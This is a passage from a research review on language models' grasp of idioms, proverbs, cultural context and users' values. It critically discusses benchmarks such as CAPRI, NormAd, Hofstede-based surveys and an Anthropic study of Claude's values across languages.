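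| Model | Choosing the idiom for a sentence | Choosing its explanation | Choosing its explanation, with the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85 | 95 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 84 | 95 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 78 | 93 | 99 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 75 | 85 | 94 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63 | 89 | 97 |
| Average of 22 | 64 | 79 | 89 |

The average score is 14 points lower for using an idiom than for explaining one. When scores are corrected for guessing, the average drops by about half, from 0.57 for explaining to 0.29 for using. Llama 3.1 70B nearly always picked the right explanation but did only slightly better than chance at choosing the idiom.

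Attia and colleagues conclude that models can often interpret figurative speech but struggle to use it appropriately. However, the two questions differ in how much knowledge they require. A model choosing an explanation is shown the right meaning, while a model choosing an idiom sees only two phrases and has to recall what they mean. Models were much worse at recalling meanings than at recognising them. When they had to explain the Egyptian idioms in their own words, a judge model gave the best performer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an average of 2.9 out of 5. The average for all 22 models was 2.2, and a 2 means that the explanation has lost the core of the meaning. Native speakers might also accept either idiom in some of the sentences, and Attia and colleagues give no human score for comparison.

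So part of the 14-point gap may come from models not knowing what the idioms mean. Researchers could check this by adding explanations of both idioms to the question. If a model still chose the wrong one, it would be having trouble applying the meanings.

*Chengyu-Bench* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of Chinese idioms, supports the same conclusion. Leading models at the time correctly judged whether an idiom was positive or negative in more than 95% of cases and spotted a misused idiom in about 85%. When they had to fill a gap in a passage without any options, they supplied the expected idiom in only about 40%. This score may understate their ability, since more than one idiom can suit a passage, much as WISDOM's exact matching rejected reasonable equivalents of proverbs. But Fu and colleagues trace most of the errors to misunderstandings of what the idioms mean.

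Model size also accounted for more of the variation between models in choosing the right idiom (about 60%) than in choosing its explanation (27%). This makes cultural competence harder to test, because the task closer to a real reply may also depend more on general ability.

### Praise or criticism

To reply well, a model often needs to know whether a remark is friendly. Three native speakers of Egyptian Arabic labelled Attia and colleagues' idioms and proverbs as positive, negative or neutral. All three agreed on 104 of 150 idioms and 105 of 198 proverbs, and the researchers tested models only on those.

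Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right about 86% of the idioms and 74% of the proverbs. All the models averaged about 50% on both, where random guessing would get a third right. When the models were given the explanation instead of the phrase, their averages rose to 72% for idioms and 68% for proverbs. Failure to interpret the phrases therefore caused a large part of the errors, but the models still got more than a quarter of the phrases wrong when given the meaning.

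The labels may explain some of those errors. Under the instructions, caution is negative and general advice is neutral, but many proverbs are both cautionary and general advice. Still, these were the clearest cases, and in conversation a model also has to respond to proverbs on which native speakers disagree. A label for the water-sellers proverb also wouldn't tell the nephew in Cairo whether his aunt was joking or scolding.

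### Judging a reply and producing one

Attia and colleagues looked at the idioms that models most often got wrong, and the pattern of errors differed markedly between understanding idioms and using them. The average scores of 79% and 64% don't show whether a model misuses the same idioms it misunderstands.

Sieker and Zarrieß (2026), in *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?*, use a more exact measure. They give a model the same item twice, once to judge someone's answer and once to produce its own, and calculate

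Δ = P(produces correctly | judges correctly) − P(produces correctly | judges wrongly)

Δ would be 1 if good judgement always led to a good answer and bad judgement to a bad one, and 0 if the two were unrelated. Across 14 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, many were better at judging than at producing answers, and a correct judgement did not reliably predict a correct answer.

Sieker and Zarrieß's tasks, in German and English, don't involve idioms. In one, a question such as "How old is the current king of France?" contains a false assumption that a good answer has to correct. They used only three older models for that task. The judging version spelled out the false assumption, while a model answering the question had to notice it unaided. The same difference may make Kinayat's explanations easier than its gaps. The harder version is the realistic one because people writing to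 a chatbot don't spell out what it should notice.

### Knowing where the user is from

Models also leave out cultural knowledge they do have. In a clue-giving game described in *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), people used stock phrases and references to *Frozen* and *Pocahontas* to hint at pictures. Models mostly avoided such references, even when the prompt invited them.

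*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested this with CAPRI, a dataset of 4,992 English conversations, each including a picture, between a chatbot and users from ten countries. In one, the user gives his name as Antoine, adds a phone number in the French format and asks for the temperature on a thermometer that shows both Fahrenheit and Celsius. A good answer is in Celsius. In other conversations, users ask about distances, speeds, room sizes and prices.

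The researchers used each conversation twice, once to ask the model where the user was from and once to have it answer the user's question. They tested Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and open models from the Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 and Llama 3.2 families. With a single clue, such as a name or a shop, the best model in each family named the right country about 80% of the time, and with two clues it was almost always right. The share of answers in the right units started between 30% and 60%, because a model can often guess the units, and rose much more slowly, even though the researchers had instructed the models to suit their answers to the user's cultural background.

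Miao and colleagues then told the models to work out the user's background before answering. This closed most of the gap in the larger models. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models still fell short, so the instruction helped only models that could carry it out.

People who had lived in the countries answered the same questions in the right units 91% of the time. That figure is slightly inflated because the researchers removed annotators whose answers were mostly wrong.

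CAPRI tests measurement units rather than values. Miao and colleagues chose units because a country standardises them, so one answer is right for nearly everyone who lives there. Antoine wants Celsius whatever his religion or politics, so learning to give it to him would teach a model nothing about what he cares about. There is no such standard answer for how he feels about his parents, his boss or the state.

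The result still bears on idiom tests. If a model can work out that Antoine is French, knows that the French use Celsius and answers in Fahrenheit anyway, then a bad reply doesn't prove ignorance, and a model that scores well on a knowledge test may still reply badly. The taarof results are consistent with this, since DeepSeek V3 followed the Persian custom far more often in Persian than in English. In a small trial with CAPRI's price questions, translating the conversations into Korean, French and Portuguese also shrank the gap for Qwen3-VL-32B.

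Another part of CAPRI shows how easily a changed answer can be mistaken for cultural understanding. The researchers asked models whether the time on a clock counted as, for example, afternoon, evening or night, which may depend on the country. The first clue about the user's country changed Gemini's answer from "evening" to "night" for nine of the ten countries, so the model responded in much the same way regardless of the country.

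### Five emails to a Japanese boss

Choosing the tone of an email involves values more than choosing a unit does. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, had GPT-4.5 translate five work emails from American English into Japanese. In each, an employee writes to a superior, for instance to ask for more time or to decline an event outside working hours.

They tried three prompts. In the first, they only asked for a translation. In the second, they said that the email was from an American to a Japanese supervisor and asked for a polite tone that would sound natural to a Japanese reader. In the third, they also explained the etiquette, such as using the supervisor's family name and title and avoiding direct refusals.

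With the plain prompt, GPT-4.5 kept the first names and only added a respectful suffix, roughly like writing "Dear Mr Kenji". With the second prompt it switched to family names, and with the third it added job titles. It dropped "I" and "you" under all three prompts, as is usual in Japanese. The directness of the emails hardly changed.

Fifty native speakers then rated how appropriate the emails were from 1 to 7, and the averages for the three prompts were 5.52, 5.72 and 5.83. Even the plain translations did fairly well, and the difference between the second and third prompts could be due to chance. Tenzer and colleagues say that users can get a noticeably better translation by adding one line about the reader. But the second prompt also included a request for politeness and an instruction to act as an expert in Japanese business etiquette. It didn't include a description of that etiquette,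 so GPT-4.5 must already have had the information about family names but not used it when given only the email.

Adapting a message to its reader can change what the writer says. In the English email asking for an extension, the employee explains that a colleague's dashboard is out of date. The translation made with the third prompt adds the phrase "my failure to check properly". A Japanese supervisor may well find this gracious, but the American employee didn't admit to this mistake in her own email, and she may not read Japanese. The raters saw only the Japanese, so their scores reflect how well the translation meets the reader's expectations, not whether the writer was willing to say it.

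Tenzer and colleagues also warn that a model may agree with a culture's values without communicating well in that culture. For example, it could endorse hierarchy in a values survey and still write a blunt email to a boss.

### "Be my cheese"

Advertisements test whether a model can write text that has the intended effect on a reader. In *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren, Ford and colleagues, 2026), seven models translated five American-style marketing emails into 15 languages, and five native speakers of each language rated the translations from 0 to 3. GPT-5 scored highest overall (2.10), followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (1.97), and Aya Expanse 8B scored lowest (1.09).

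The raters also scored particular phrases. Holidays averaged 2.20 and cultural concepts 2.19, but idioms averaged only 1.65 and puns 1.45. A cheese shop's Valentine's Day subject line, "Will you brie mine?", was often translated as "be my cheese", which keeps the literal meaning but loses the pun on "be mine" that gave the line its appeal.

The order of the categories is plausible, but the test had only four idioms and four puns. The thirteen "cultural concepts" include "birthday present", "Happy Birthday" and "Zoom call", which are easy to translate, so the gap between them and the idioms is weak evidence about culture. The raters also agreed least about puns. Puns are hard for anyone to translate because they depend on words that happen to sound alike in one language, and the study has no human translations to show how well a professional would have done.

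A translator who can't keep a pun can replace it. An earlier paper also called *Be My Cheese?* (Van Doren and Holland, 2025) describes a smaller pilot in which one model turned "feline good" into a Swedish phrase meaning "purr with joy", which keeps the cat reference and the cheerful tone. Another model replaced "Singles Day" with "Pepero Day" for Korean readers. The researchers count this as a success, and the two days share a date. But Koreans mostly spend Pepero Day giving biscuit sticks to friends and sweethearts, so an advertisement aimed at single people may no longer work.

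Researchers can't yet leave such judgements to models. *Puns Lost in Translation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash often labelled literal French translations of English puns as keeping the wordplay. A model that fails to detect the loss of a pun is unlikely to look for a replacement.

### When the culture doesn't fit the user

Instructing a model to infer where the user is from and answer accordingly worked for thermometers, but it is risky for values. Suppose Yuki works at a small software company in Osaka where everyone uses first names. She asks a chatbot to write a message telling her boss that she can't work on Saturday. A model that follows the etiquette in Tenzer and colleagues' third prompt would address him by family name and title and apologise at length, and he might wonder what he had done to upset her.

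A model can make this mistake when all it knows about the user is the language they write in. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) hypothesises that models tailor their answers to a culture they associate with the prompt's language, so a question in Spanish may get a Mexican answer. This may suit Mexican users, but the user could be from Bolivia or Spain. In Llama 3.1 8B, this tailoring grew sharply in the later layers, the stages of processing closest to the model's answer.

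Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured how far models replace a person with a group. They took the answers of 1,000 real people to a values survey and gave seven models a short profile of each person, with details such as age, education, occupation and continent. The models then predicted the person's answers. A prediction counts as pulled towards the group when

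distance(prediction, group's typical answers) < distance(person's own answers, group's typical answers)

Comparing people with random members of their own group gives a rate of about 50%. The rate was 81% for GPT-5.1, 83% for Qwen2.5-72B, and 28% for Llama 3.1 8B, which seemed to make little use of the profiles.

Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping. The word fits what happens to the individual, but a high rate doesn't mean the model guessed badly. To minimize error, someone who knows only a stranger's age, schooling and continent should guess close to the middle of the group. Doing this for everyone would produce a rate close to 100%. The profiles made GPT-5.1's predictions slightly more accurate, raising their average correlation with people's real answers from 0.58 to 0.61. The harm comes when a model treats such a guess as the user's own opinion, or sticks to it after the user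 has given better evidence.

When the researchers replaced the profiles with simulated conversations about careers or investments, GPT-5.1's rate fell from 81% to 32%, which they see as a partial solution. But the correlation with people's real answers also fell, to 0.54 for careers and 0.57 for investments, which is lower than with no information at all. GPT-5.1's answers had moved away from the group's without getting closer to the individual's. Someone who asks about a pension may reveal very little about their views on religion or family, so a model that infers those values from the conversation is still guessing, just from different information.

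### When to ask

Yuki's chatbot could simply ask whether she and her boss use first names. A rough rule is that a model should ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that its best guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong reply and c is the cost of asking. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the formal email is wrong for Yuki's office, and that putting it right would take her half an hour. The expected loss is six minutes, and the question takes her a few seconds. For Antoine's thermometer, a wrong guess costs him only a quick conversion, so asking would waste more time than it saved. The model can also avoid the choice by giving both units.

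The numbers are invented, and the rule works only if the user can answer. Yuki can easily say whether her office uses first names, but she would find it much harder to say how much she values hierarchy, and that answer might not help with the email.

Models rarely ask for clarification, even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions in English, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", a part that several actresses have played on film. When the researchers asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised the ambiguous ones, often 60% to 80% of the time. When the models only had to answer, they asked for clarification at most about 5% of the time.

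The models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and newer ones may ask more. They also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their apparent insight was only a tendency to say yes. Still, the pattern matches CAPRI, where models could state something about the user when asked but then answered as if they didn't know it.

Asking what an indirect remark meant can also embarrass the person who made it. If Yuki's chatbot offers to draft a second email and she replies "maybe later", the question "Do you mean no?" makes her say what she was trying not to say. The chatbot would do better to drop the offer and let her raise it again. Asking the nephew in Cairo whether his aunt was smiling wouldn't embarrass anyone, because the hint was hers and not his.

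## How a model's grasp of values is measured

To find out whether a figurative-speech test predicts a model's grasp of values, researchers must also measure that grasp another way. Several such measures exist, but they don't all measure the same thing.

### Three meanings of value competence

Suppose Noura, an accountant in Riyadh, tells a chatbot that a firm in Jeddah has offered her a better job and that her parents want her to stay. She asks what she should do. A researcher who wants to know how well the chatbot handles values could examine any of these:

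- Expressed values: what do the chatbot's own answers favour? For example, does it usually advise people to take the job or to listen to their parents?
- Knowledge of a population: what does it know about Saudis in general? Could it estimate how many of them want a job that their family respects?
- Inference about the user: what does it work out about Noura? She may want encouragement to go, or a way to stay without regretting it.

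Inference about the user is the ability that matters most here, because it is what fails when a chatbot misreads Noura. The chatbot's expressed values affect the advice she gets, but they reveal little about whether it understands her. A chatbot that favours independence can still recognise that Noura wants to stay.

The values a model expresses can also differ from what it knows about people's values. The Argument, an online magazine, reports that chatbots strongly disagree with putting a son's education before a daughter's, whether the question is in Hindi, Arabic or English. Many people around the world would favor the son, and the chatbots may know this even though they disagree.

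Knowledge of a population helps a model make a first guess about a user like Noura when her message contains little information, but what she writes is better evidence about her.

A model's answers don't show what it infers about who the user is. In Miao and colleagues' experiment on measurement units, some conversations contained no clue to the user's country. Qwen3-VL-32B predicted that these users were American 94% of the time, yet the models mostly answered in metric units, which few Americans use.

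### From a question to a distance

Most measures of a model's values come from questionnaires that social scientists wrote for people. Since the 1980s, researchers running the World Values Survey have asked nationally representative samples about religion, family, politics and tolerance. Researchers use the 24 questions in the Values Survey Module, by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, to calculate a country's scores on six dimensions, such as individualism and power distance (how far people accept inequalities of power).

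The usual procedure has four steps:

1. The researcher gives the model a question with numbered answers. The first one in Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) asks how important it would be, in an ideal job, to have enough time for personal or home life. The answers run from 1 ("of utmost importance") to 5 ("of very little or no importance").
2. The model chooses a number. If it answers as itself, the number reflects its expressed values. If the prompt tells it to answer as an average Egyptian, the number reflects what it knows about Egyptians.
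3. The researcher either keeps the answers separate or combines several of them into a score for one dimension.
4. The researcher calculates how far the result is from the figure for people in a given country.

A value survey score measures how closely a model's answers match those of people in a given country. The survey involves no user, so it can't test how well a model infers a user's values or intentions.

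With separate answers, the researcher calculates the distance between the country and the model on each question, then averages the distances over all the questions. Suppose a question has options numbered 1 to 4, the average answer in a country is 1.9, and the model answers 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, the country is at (1.9 − 1)/3 = 0.30 and the model at (3 − 1)/3 = 0.67, so the distance is 0.37.

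As with the ratings of English proverbs, an average near the middle can hide strong disagreement. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) avoid this by comparing the whole spread of a model's answers with the spread of people's answers.

Hofstede's scores take more work. The formula for individualism is

individualism = 35 × (S − H) + 35 × (R − I) + C

S, H, R and I are the answers about job security, time for home life, a job that family and friends respect, and interesting work. C is a constant that the researcher chooses to move the scores into a convenient range. Suppose a model gives these answers when it plays an average Saudi and an average American:

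| | As a Saudi | As an American |
|---|---|---|
| Job security (S) | 1 | 2 |
| Time for home life (H) | 2 | 2 |
| Respected job (R) | 2 | 3 |
| Interesting work (I) | 2 | 2 |
| Individualism, before adding C | −35 | 35 |

Hofstede's published scores are 25 for Saudi Arabia and 91 for the United States. If the constant C is 0, the model playing a Saudi is 60 points away from the Saudi score. If C is 60, it matches exactly. Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, point out that the constants behind the published scores are unknown, so the distance between a model and a country has no definite value. They compare the differences between countries' scores instead, because C cancels out. In the example, the model's Saudi score is 70 points below its American one, close to the published difference of 66.

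The example also shows how much a single answer can change the score. If the model playing a Saudi had chosen 2 for job security, its score would have risen by 35 points, more than half the published gap between the two countries. In a survey of hundreds of people, changing one person's answer makes almost no difference to the score.

Asseri and Asseri applied their method to JEV, a model from September 2026 that gives a probability for each answer instead of writing text. When they had it play a Saudi instead of an American, its answers moved 87% of the published distance in the expected direction in English, but only 62% in Arabic. On long-term orientation, its answers moved the wrong way in both languages. Translation may explain part of the gap between English and Arabic, because the volunteers' translations on Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* page are posted without a quality check.

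A more basic problem is that people's answers don't reproduce the published scores either. Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, put half of the questionnaire's questions to 22,863 people in 57 countries. The new country scores correlated with the published ones at 0.23 for individualism, 0.17 for power distance and 0.28 for indulgence. Most of the participants were students, which may have weakened the match. But a model that answered exactly as these people did would score poorly on the value survey.

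### Twenty countries and ten models

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to ten models and told them to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries, in each of 20 languages. Five models were American (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3) and five were Chinese (DeepSeek V2.5, GLM-4 and three sizes of Qwen 2.5). Their makers have since replaced all ten models.

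Whichever country the models were playing, their answers came out near the middle of nearly every scale. By simple distance, they matched India best, but only because India's published scores are close to the average of all the countries. The researchers therefore ranked countries by a ratio:

deviation ratio = country's distance from the average of all countries / model's distance from the country

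The United States scored highest, at 1.99, followed by Germany at 1.13. China scored 0.87, Egypt 0.80 and Bangladesh, in last place, 0.59. Even the Chinese models matched the United States better than they matched China. The ranking correlated strongly with the size of a country's economy and the amount of web text in its main language, but the United States is so far ahead on all of these that it may account for much of the correlation.

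A program that ignored the country and always gave the average of all countries would have a ratio of 1 for every country, because its distance from each country would equal that country's distance from the average. Fifteen of the 20 countries scored below 1, so for those countries the models did worse on average, by this measure, than such a program. The unknown constants affect these distances too, so the exact order of the countries means little.

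Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2025), in *LLMs and Cultural Values*, gave ten models 63 questions from Hofstede's questionnaire and the World Values Survey in 11 languages. The models' answers stayed closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Naming a culture in the prompt brought the answers closer to that culture's values than writing the prompt in its language did. Doing both was no better than naming the culture in an English prompt.

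Results for newer models can be strange. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) reports that GPT-5's distance from China was 237 with no instructions about culture, 181 when the prompt told it to answer as someone from China, and only 84 when the prompt told it to answer as someone from Iran. Either GPT-5 knew little about how people in the two countries answer surveys, or the distances are a poor measure of what it knew.

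### When the format matters more than the country

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave 180 opinion questions to five models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large) and changed only the format. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data. A researcher could therefore make a model look more like one country than another just by reversing the order of the answers.

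Leaving out a neutral option can also make a model appear to have a preference. Another research group had reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others, but their test required it to choose one of two options every time. When Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison with "no preference" as an option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries.

They also told the models to answer as people from particular countries. With one prompt, the models' answers were on average six times as far from people's answers as different countries' answers were from each other. With a prompt tuned on human answers, they were about twice as far. This comparison is probably too harsh. The human figures seem to be national averages, so one might be 0.45, but a model choosing among four options can only score 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. Even the closest of these scores would miss that average.

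Some results hold when the format changes. Asseri and Asseri asked JEV their questions in eight ways, including with the answer options in reverse order, and the difference between its Saudi and American answers kept the same overall direction every time. Khan and colleagues conclude that researchers should check how much the results depend on the format and commit to their methods in advance, not that such surveys are worthless. Many papers report a survey score from only one format, which is weak evidence about a model.

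### Two judgements in one answer

NormAd tests cultural knowledge with stories instead of a survey. It has 2,615 short stories about everyday manners in 75 countries, and a model decides whether the behaviour in each story is acceptable, answering "yes", "no" or "neither". The model is also given a specific rule of etiquette, a broad value with the name of a country, or only the name of a country. Accuracy falls as this information becomes vaguer, which looks like evidence that models don't know the manners of the countries named.

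*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), an audit from November, gives a different explanation for much of the fall. "Neither" is the correct answer when the rule has nothing to do with the story. In one story, originally about Austria, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving. NormAd pairs it with the country Peru and a rule about dressing neatly. A model shown only "Peru" can't tell that the rule is irrelevant, as a model shown the rule could, so it reasonably judges the guest's manners and is marked wrong.

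Gemini 3.8 Flash got 93% of all the stories right when it saw the rule and 65% when it saw only the country. With only the country, it still recognised 96% of the acceptable behaviour and 91% of the unacceptable behaviour, but it got all 797 "neither" stories wrong. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 90% to 56%. It also missed nearly all the "neither" stories, and it recognised only 62% of the unacceptable behaviour. The overall scores don't show this difference between the models.

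Singh and colleagues recommend asking separately whether a norm applies and whether the behaviour follows it. Gemini and GPT kept the two questions separate when the prompt included the rule. Five small open models often didn't, and were more likely to label a rule irrelevant when someone had broken it. Their audit covers only one test and has no human scores for comparison.

In Noura's case, too, a chatbot may know that many Saudi parents expect a say in where their daughter works, but it still has to judge whether her parents are insisting on having a say or will simply miss her.

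### Countries, people and situations

Nearly all of these measures equate country with culture. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn do this too and call it "a gross simplification", but they think it can still reveal broad patterns. That is a fair defence when testing whether models lean towards American answers, but a weaker one when testing whether a model understands a particular Egyptian. The aunt and the nephew in Cairo share a nationality and may still disagree about almost everything.

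Re3Culture, a dataset from October 2026, addresses these objections most thoroughly. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* The dataset records the values of more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each person filled in two values questionnaires, one of them Hofstede's. They then chose situations they considered realistic and important in their culture, ranked the values that should guide a response, and wrote the response. They did this once for their own views and once for what they thought their community expected.

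On one questionnaire, demographic groups within the same culture differed by 0.31 on average, while the four cultures differed from each other by 0.35. Knowing someone's country therefore reveals less about their values than national averages suggest.

Yao and colleagues also checked whether people's questionnaire answers matched the priorities they set in real situations. When a person ranked two values in a situation, their questionnaire answers put the two in the same order about 53% of the time. Random guessing would match 50% of the time.

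The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a language model converted people's own descriptions of their values into the questionnaire's ten categories, and any errors would push the result towards 50%. But people's priorities also changed with the topic. On average, they ranked conformity above self-direction in questions about law and social justice, but well below it in questions about their own life choices. So Noura could truthfully say in a survey that family comes first and still move to Jeddah.

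A person's own questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what she would put first in a given situation, and her country's average is probably a worse one. This is a serious problem for anyone checking a proverb test against a values survey.

People can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, which makes it harder to judge a model by its conclusions. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean cared most about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public safety and social order. A model could predict either person's conclusion correctly but misunderstand the reason for it, and would then give bad advice about a true story that might cause a panic.

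When models simulated members of these communities, the models' answers were usually closer to what people thought their community expected than to what they wanted for themselves. A model with this bias might tell Noura what Saudis think other Saudis would say.

Re3Culture could support a proper test of whether a model can infer an individual's values. Researchers could show the model what one participant wrote about one family dilemma and ask it to rank that person's values in another dilemma. The model would show that it understood the individual only if its ranking were more accurate than one copied from another member of the same community.

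### Claude's warmth in Arabic

Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, from July 2026, examines the values Claude expresses in real conversations. The company sampled 309,815 conversations in which people gave Claude a subjective task, such as advising them on a conflict with a friend. It sampled equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and 20 languages.

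The researchers began with 3,307 values from an earlier Anthropic study, *Values in the Wild* (2025), and merged them by hand into 339. Claude then labelled each value as present or absent in its replies. The researchers derived four scales, including warmth versus rigour and deference versus caution, from the values that tended to appear together. These scales capture only 15% of the variation between conversations.

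Claude's replies were warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Warmer replies used more polite language and humour, and praised people's ideas and work more. Arabic replies were also the most deferential, and English ones the most cautious. The researchers controlled for the topic, the task and the values that users expressed, so the differences can't be explained by Arabic speakers asking about more personal matters alone. Anthropic gives the example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and may come away with different ideas of how good it is.

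The study measures the values Claude expresses, so the Arabic result doesn't show that Claude has learned what Arabic speakers value. Anthropic didn't ask users what they wanted or how the replies affected them. Anthropic also doesn't know what causes the differences between languages, or how many of them are desirable. It suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work less well in languages with less data, or that the text in some languages may come from different kinds of writing. Either could make Claude warmer in Arabic without giving it any insight into the people who write to it.

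An average also can't show whether a model was warm to the right people. Suppose that 60 of 100 Arabic speakers want encouragement about their business plans and 40 want blunt criticism. One model encourages exactly the 60 who want it. Another encourages 60 people at random. Both are equally warm on average, but the second suits only about 52 people: 36 who wanted encouragement and got it, and 16 who wanted criticism and got it.

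Polite formulas are common in Arabic, so Claude may also have labelled some routine courtesies as warmth. The replies to Iranian taxi drivers showed that a polite reply can be wrong.

Changing the prompt language doesn't shift every model's answers in the same direction. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts in English with prompts in users' native languages, naming the country in both. Claude's answers became more collectivist in the native languages, while Gemini's seemed to become more individualist. A shift in the values a model expresses therefore doesn't prove that they have moved closer to the speakers' values.

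A reply's warmth could even conceal a misunderstanding. Suppose Salma, who is about to put her savings into a bakery in Amman, asks Claude in Arabic to look over her plan. If she wants to hear what is wrong with it, and Claude praises her courage and mentions the rent only in passing, Claude has misread her, and she may not notice until the rent is due. Anthropic proposes interviewing users about their trust in Claude and the quality of the decisions it helps them make. An interviewer could also ask Salma what she had hoped to hear.

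## Does a poor score predict misread intentions and values?

No published study appears to have directly tested whether a model's figurative score predicts how well it reads users' intentions and values, after allowing for its general ability. Researchers have measured how well models understand figurative speech, how well they read intentions and how much they know about a population's values, but mostly in separate studies with different models. Attia, Diab and Solorio wrote in *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (August 2026) that whether figurative and cultural knowledge support one another in language models "remains untested". Their own experiment fills part of the gap, but it measures knowledge about a culture, not inferences about a user.

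The nearest evidence concerns neighbouring skills, and it is mixed.

### Speech acts and implicature in Korean

*Evaluating Large language models on Understanding Korean indirect Speech acts* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models by giving them short scenes in Korean and asking what the speaker was doing with a remark. Each remark appears in two scenes. For example, "Tomorrow's dinner menu is beef steak" is information when a daughter has asked what is for dinner tomorrow, but a promise when she has just said that she would like some beef.

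For 11 of the models, the researchers compared these scores with scores on an earlier test of implicature, and they report a correlation of 0.67. They used Kendall's tau, which compares the models two at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Eleven models make 55 pairs. A τ of 0.67 means the two tests rank about 46 of those pairs in the same order and 9 in opposite orders.

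With only eleven models, the true figure could be very different. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 0.31 to 0.86, which is too narrow because it treats the models as independent, and eight of them are versions of GPT, Claude 3 or Mistral. The models all date from 2023 and 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

The 0.67 also doesn't match the scores that Koo and colleagues published. Recalculating τ from those scores, with the four kinds of implicature averaged, gives about 0.51, with an interval from 0.07 to 0.78. So there is probably some link, but these data are not enough to tell whether it is weak or strong.

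General ability may not fully explain the link. In the same recalculation, implicature scores correlate much more strongly with scores on indirect remarks (0.57) than with scores on direct ones (0.22). If more capable models simply did better at everything, both correlations should be high. But Claude 3 Opus, the best model on implicature, did rather badly on direct remarks, and with eleven models, one such result can lower a correlation.

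Both tests concern indirect speech, so the correlation between them relates one way of reading intentions to another. It provides little evidence about idioms or proverbs.

### Metaphors and indirect requests

PILAPS comes closer, because it tests the same eight models on both metaphors and indirect requests. Cao and colleagues don't report the correlation between the two sets of scores, but it can be calculated from their results. On a scale from −1 to 1, it is 0.44 in English and 0.85 in Mandarin.

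The link is stronger in Mandarin mostly because of Llama-3.2-3B, the smallest of the eight models. In English it understood 45% of the metaphors but 88% of the indirect requests, while in Mandarin it understood about a third of each. Without it, the correlation rises to 0.76 in English and falls to 0.58 in Mandarin, so the link becomes stronger in English.

Readers can often work out a new metaphor from the situation, as they can a hint, so these two skills may be closer to each other than either is to knowing a community's idioms.

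### Beliefs, desires and pragmatics

A much larger study, *On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026), tested 48 open models on 22 sets of theory-of-mind questions and 16 sets of pragmatics questions, all in English. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what other people believe, want and intend. The models' average scores on the two kinds of questions correlated at 0.68. With 48 models the 95% interval is narrower, roughly 0.49 to 0.81, though many of these models are also closely related.

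The researchers then asked whether general language ability could explain the link. They predicted each model's pragmatics score from its size, its type of training and one further score. The predictions were better when that further score measured theory of mind than when it came from two general language tests, one on grammar and one on whether one sentence follows from another. This is a meaningful check that few studies of this kind make, but grammar and simple inference are a narrow measure of general ability. A broader measure that included mathematics, factual knowledge and long reasoning problems might have predicted pragmatics as well as theory of mind did.

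In 20 of the models, the researchers also found the units that responded most to stories about mental states, at most 1% of the total, and set them to zero. Accuracy fell on both theory of mind and pragmatics, and by slightly more than when they zeroed the same number of unresponsive units. This suggests that the two skills rely on some of the same units. However, accuracy didn't clearly fall more on pragmatics than on general language tests, and in a further check the models got worse by a similar amount at keeping track of where objects are. Some of what the two skills share may be a general ability to keep track of details, which both a story about hidden keys and a conversation require.

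Before these results, *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) argued that a tight link between pragmatics and theory of mind would be a new kind of evidence that the two abilities are intertwined, while models that were good at pragmatics and bad at theory of mind would show that pragmatics doesn't strictly need it. A correlation of 0.68 could include both models whose two abilities match and models that are good at pragmatics but bad at theory of mind.

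### Knowledge without respect

*AdaCultureSafe* (2026), however, found almost no correlation in any model tested between what the model knew about a culture and how respectfully it responded on cultural matters. Nearly all the knowledge scores were above 80%. GPT-4o mini knew more than the open models in the comparison but responded less respectfully.

High scores may partly explain the weak correlation, because when a model gets nearly every knowledge question right, its knowledge varies too little to correlate strongly with anything. Still, the result agrees with CAPRI, where models could tell which country a user came from but then answered in the wrong units, and with MAPS, where the models that remembered the most proverbs weren't always the best at interpreting them.

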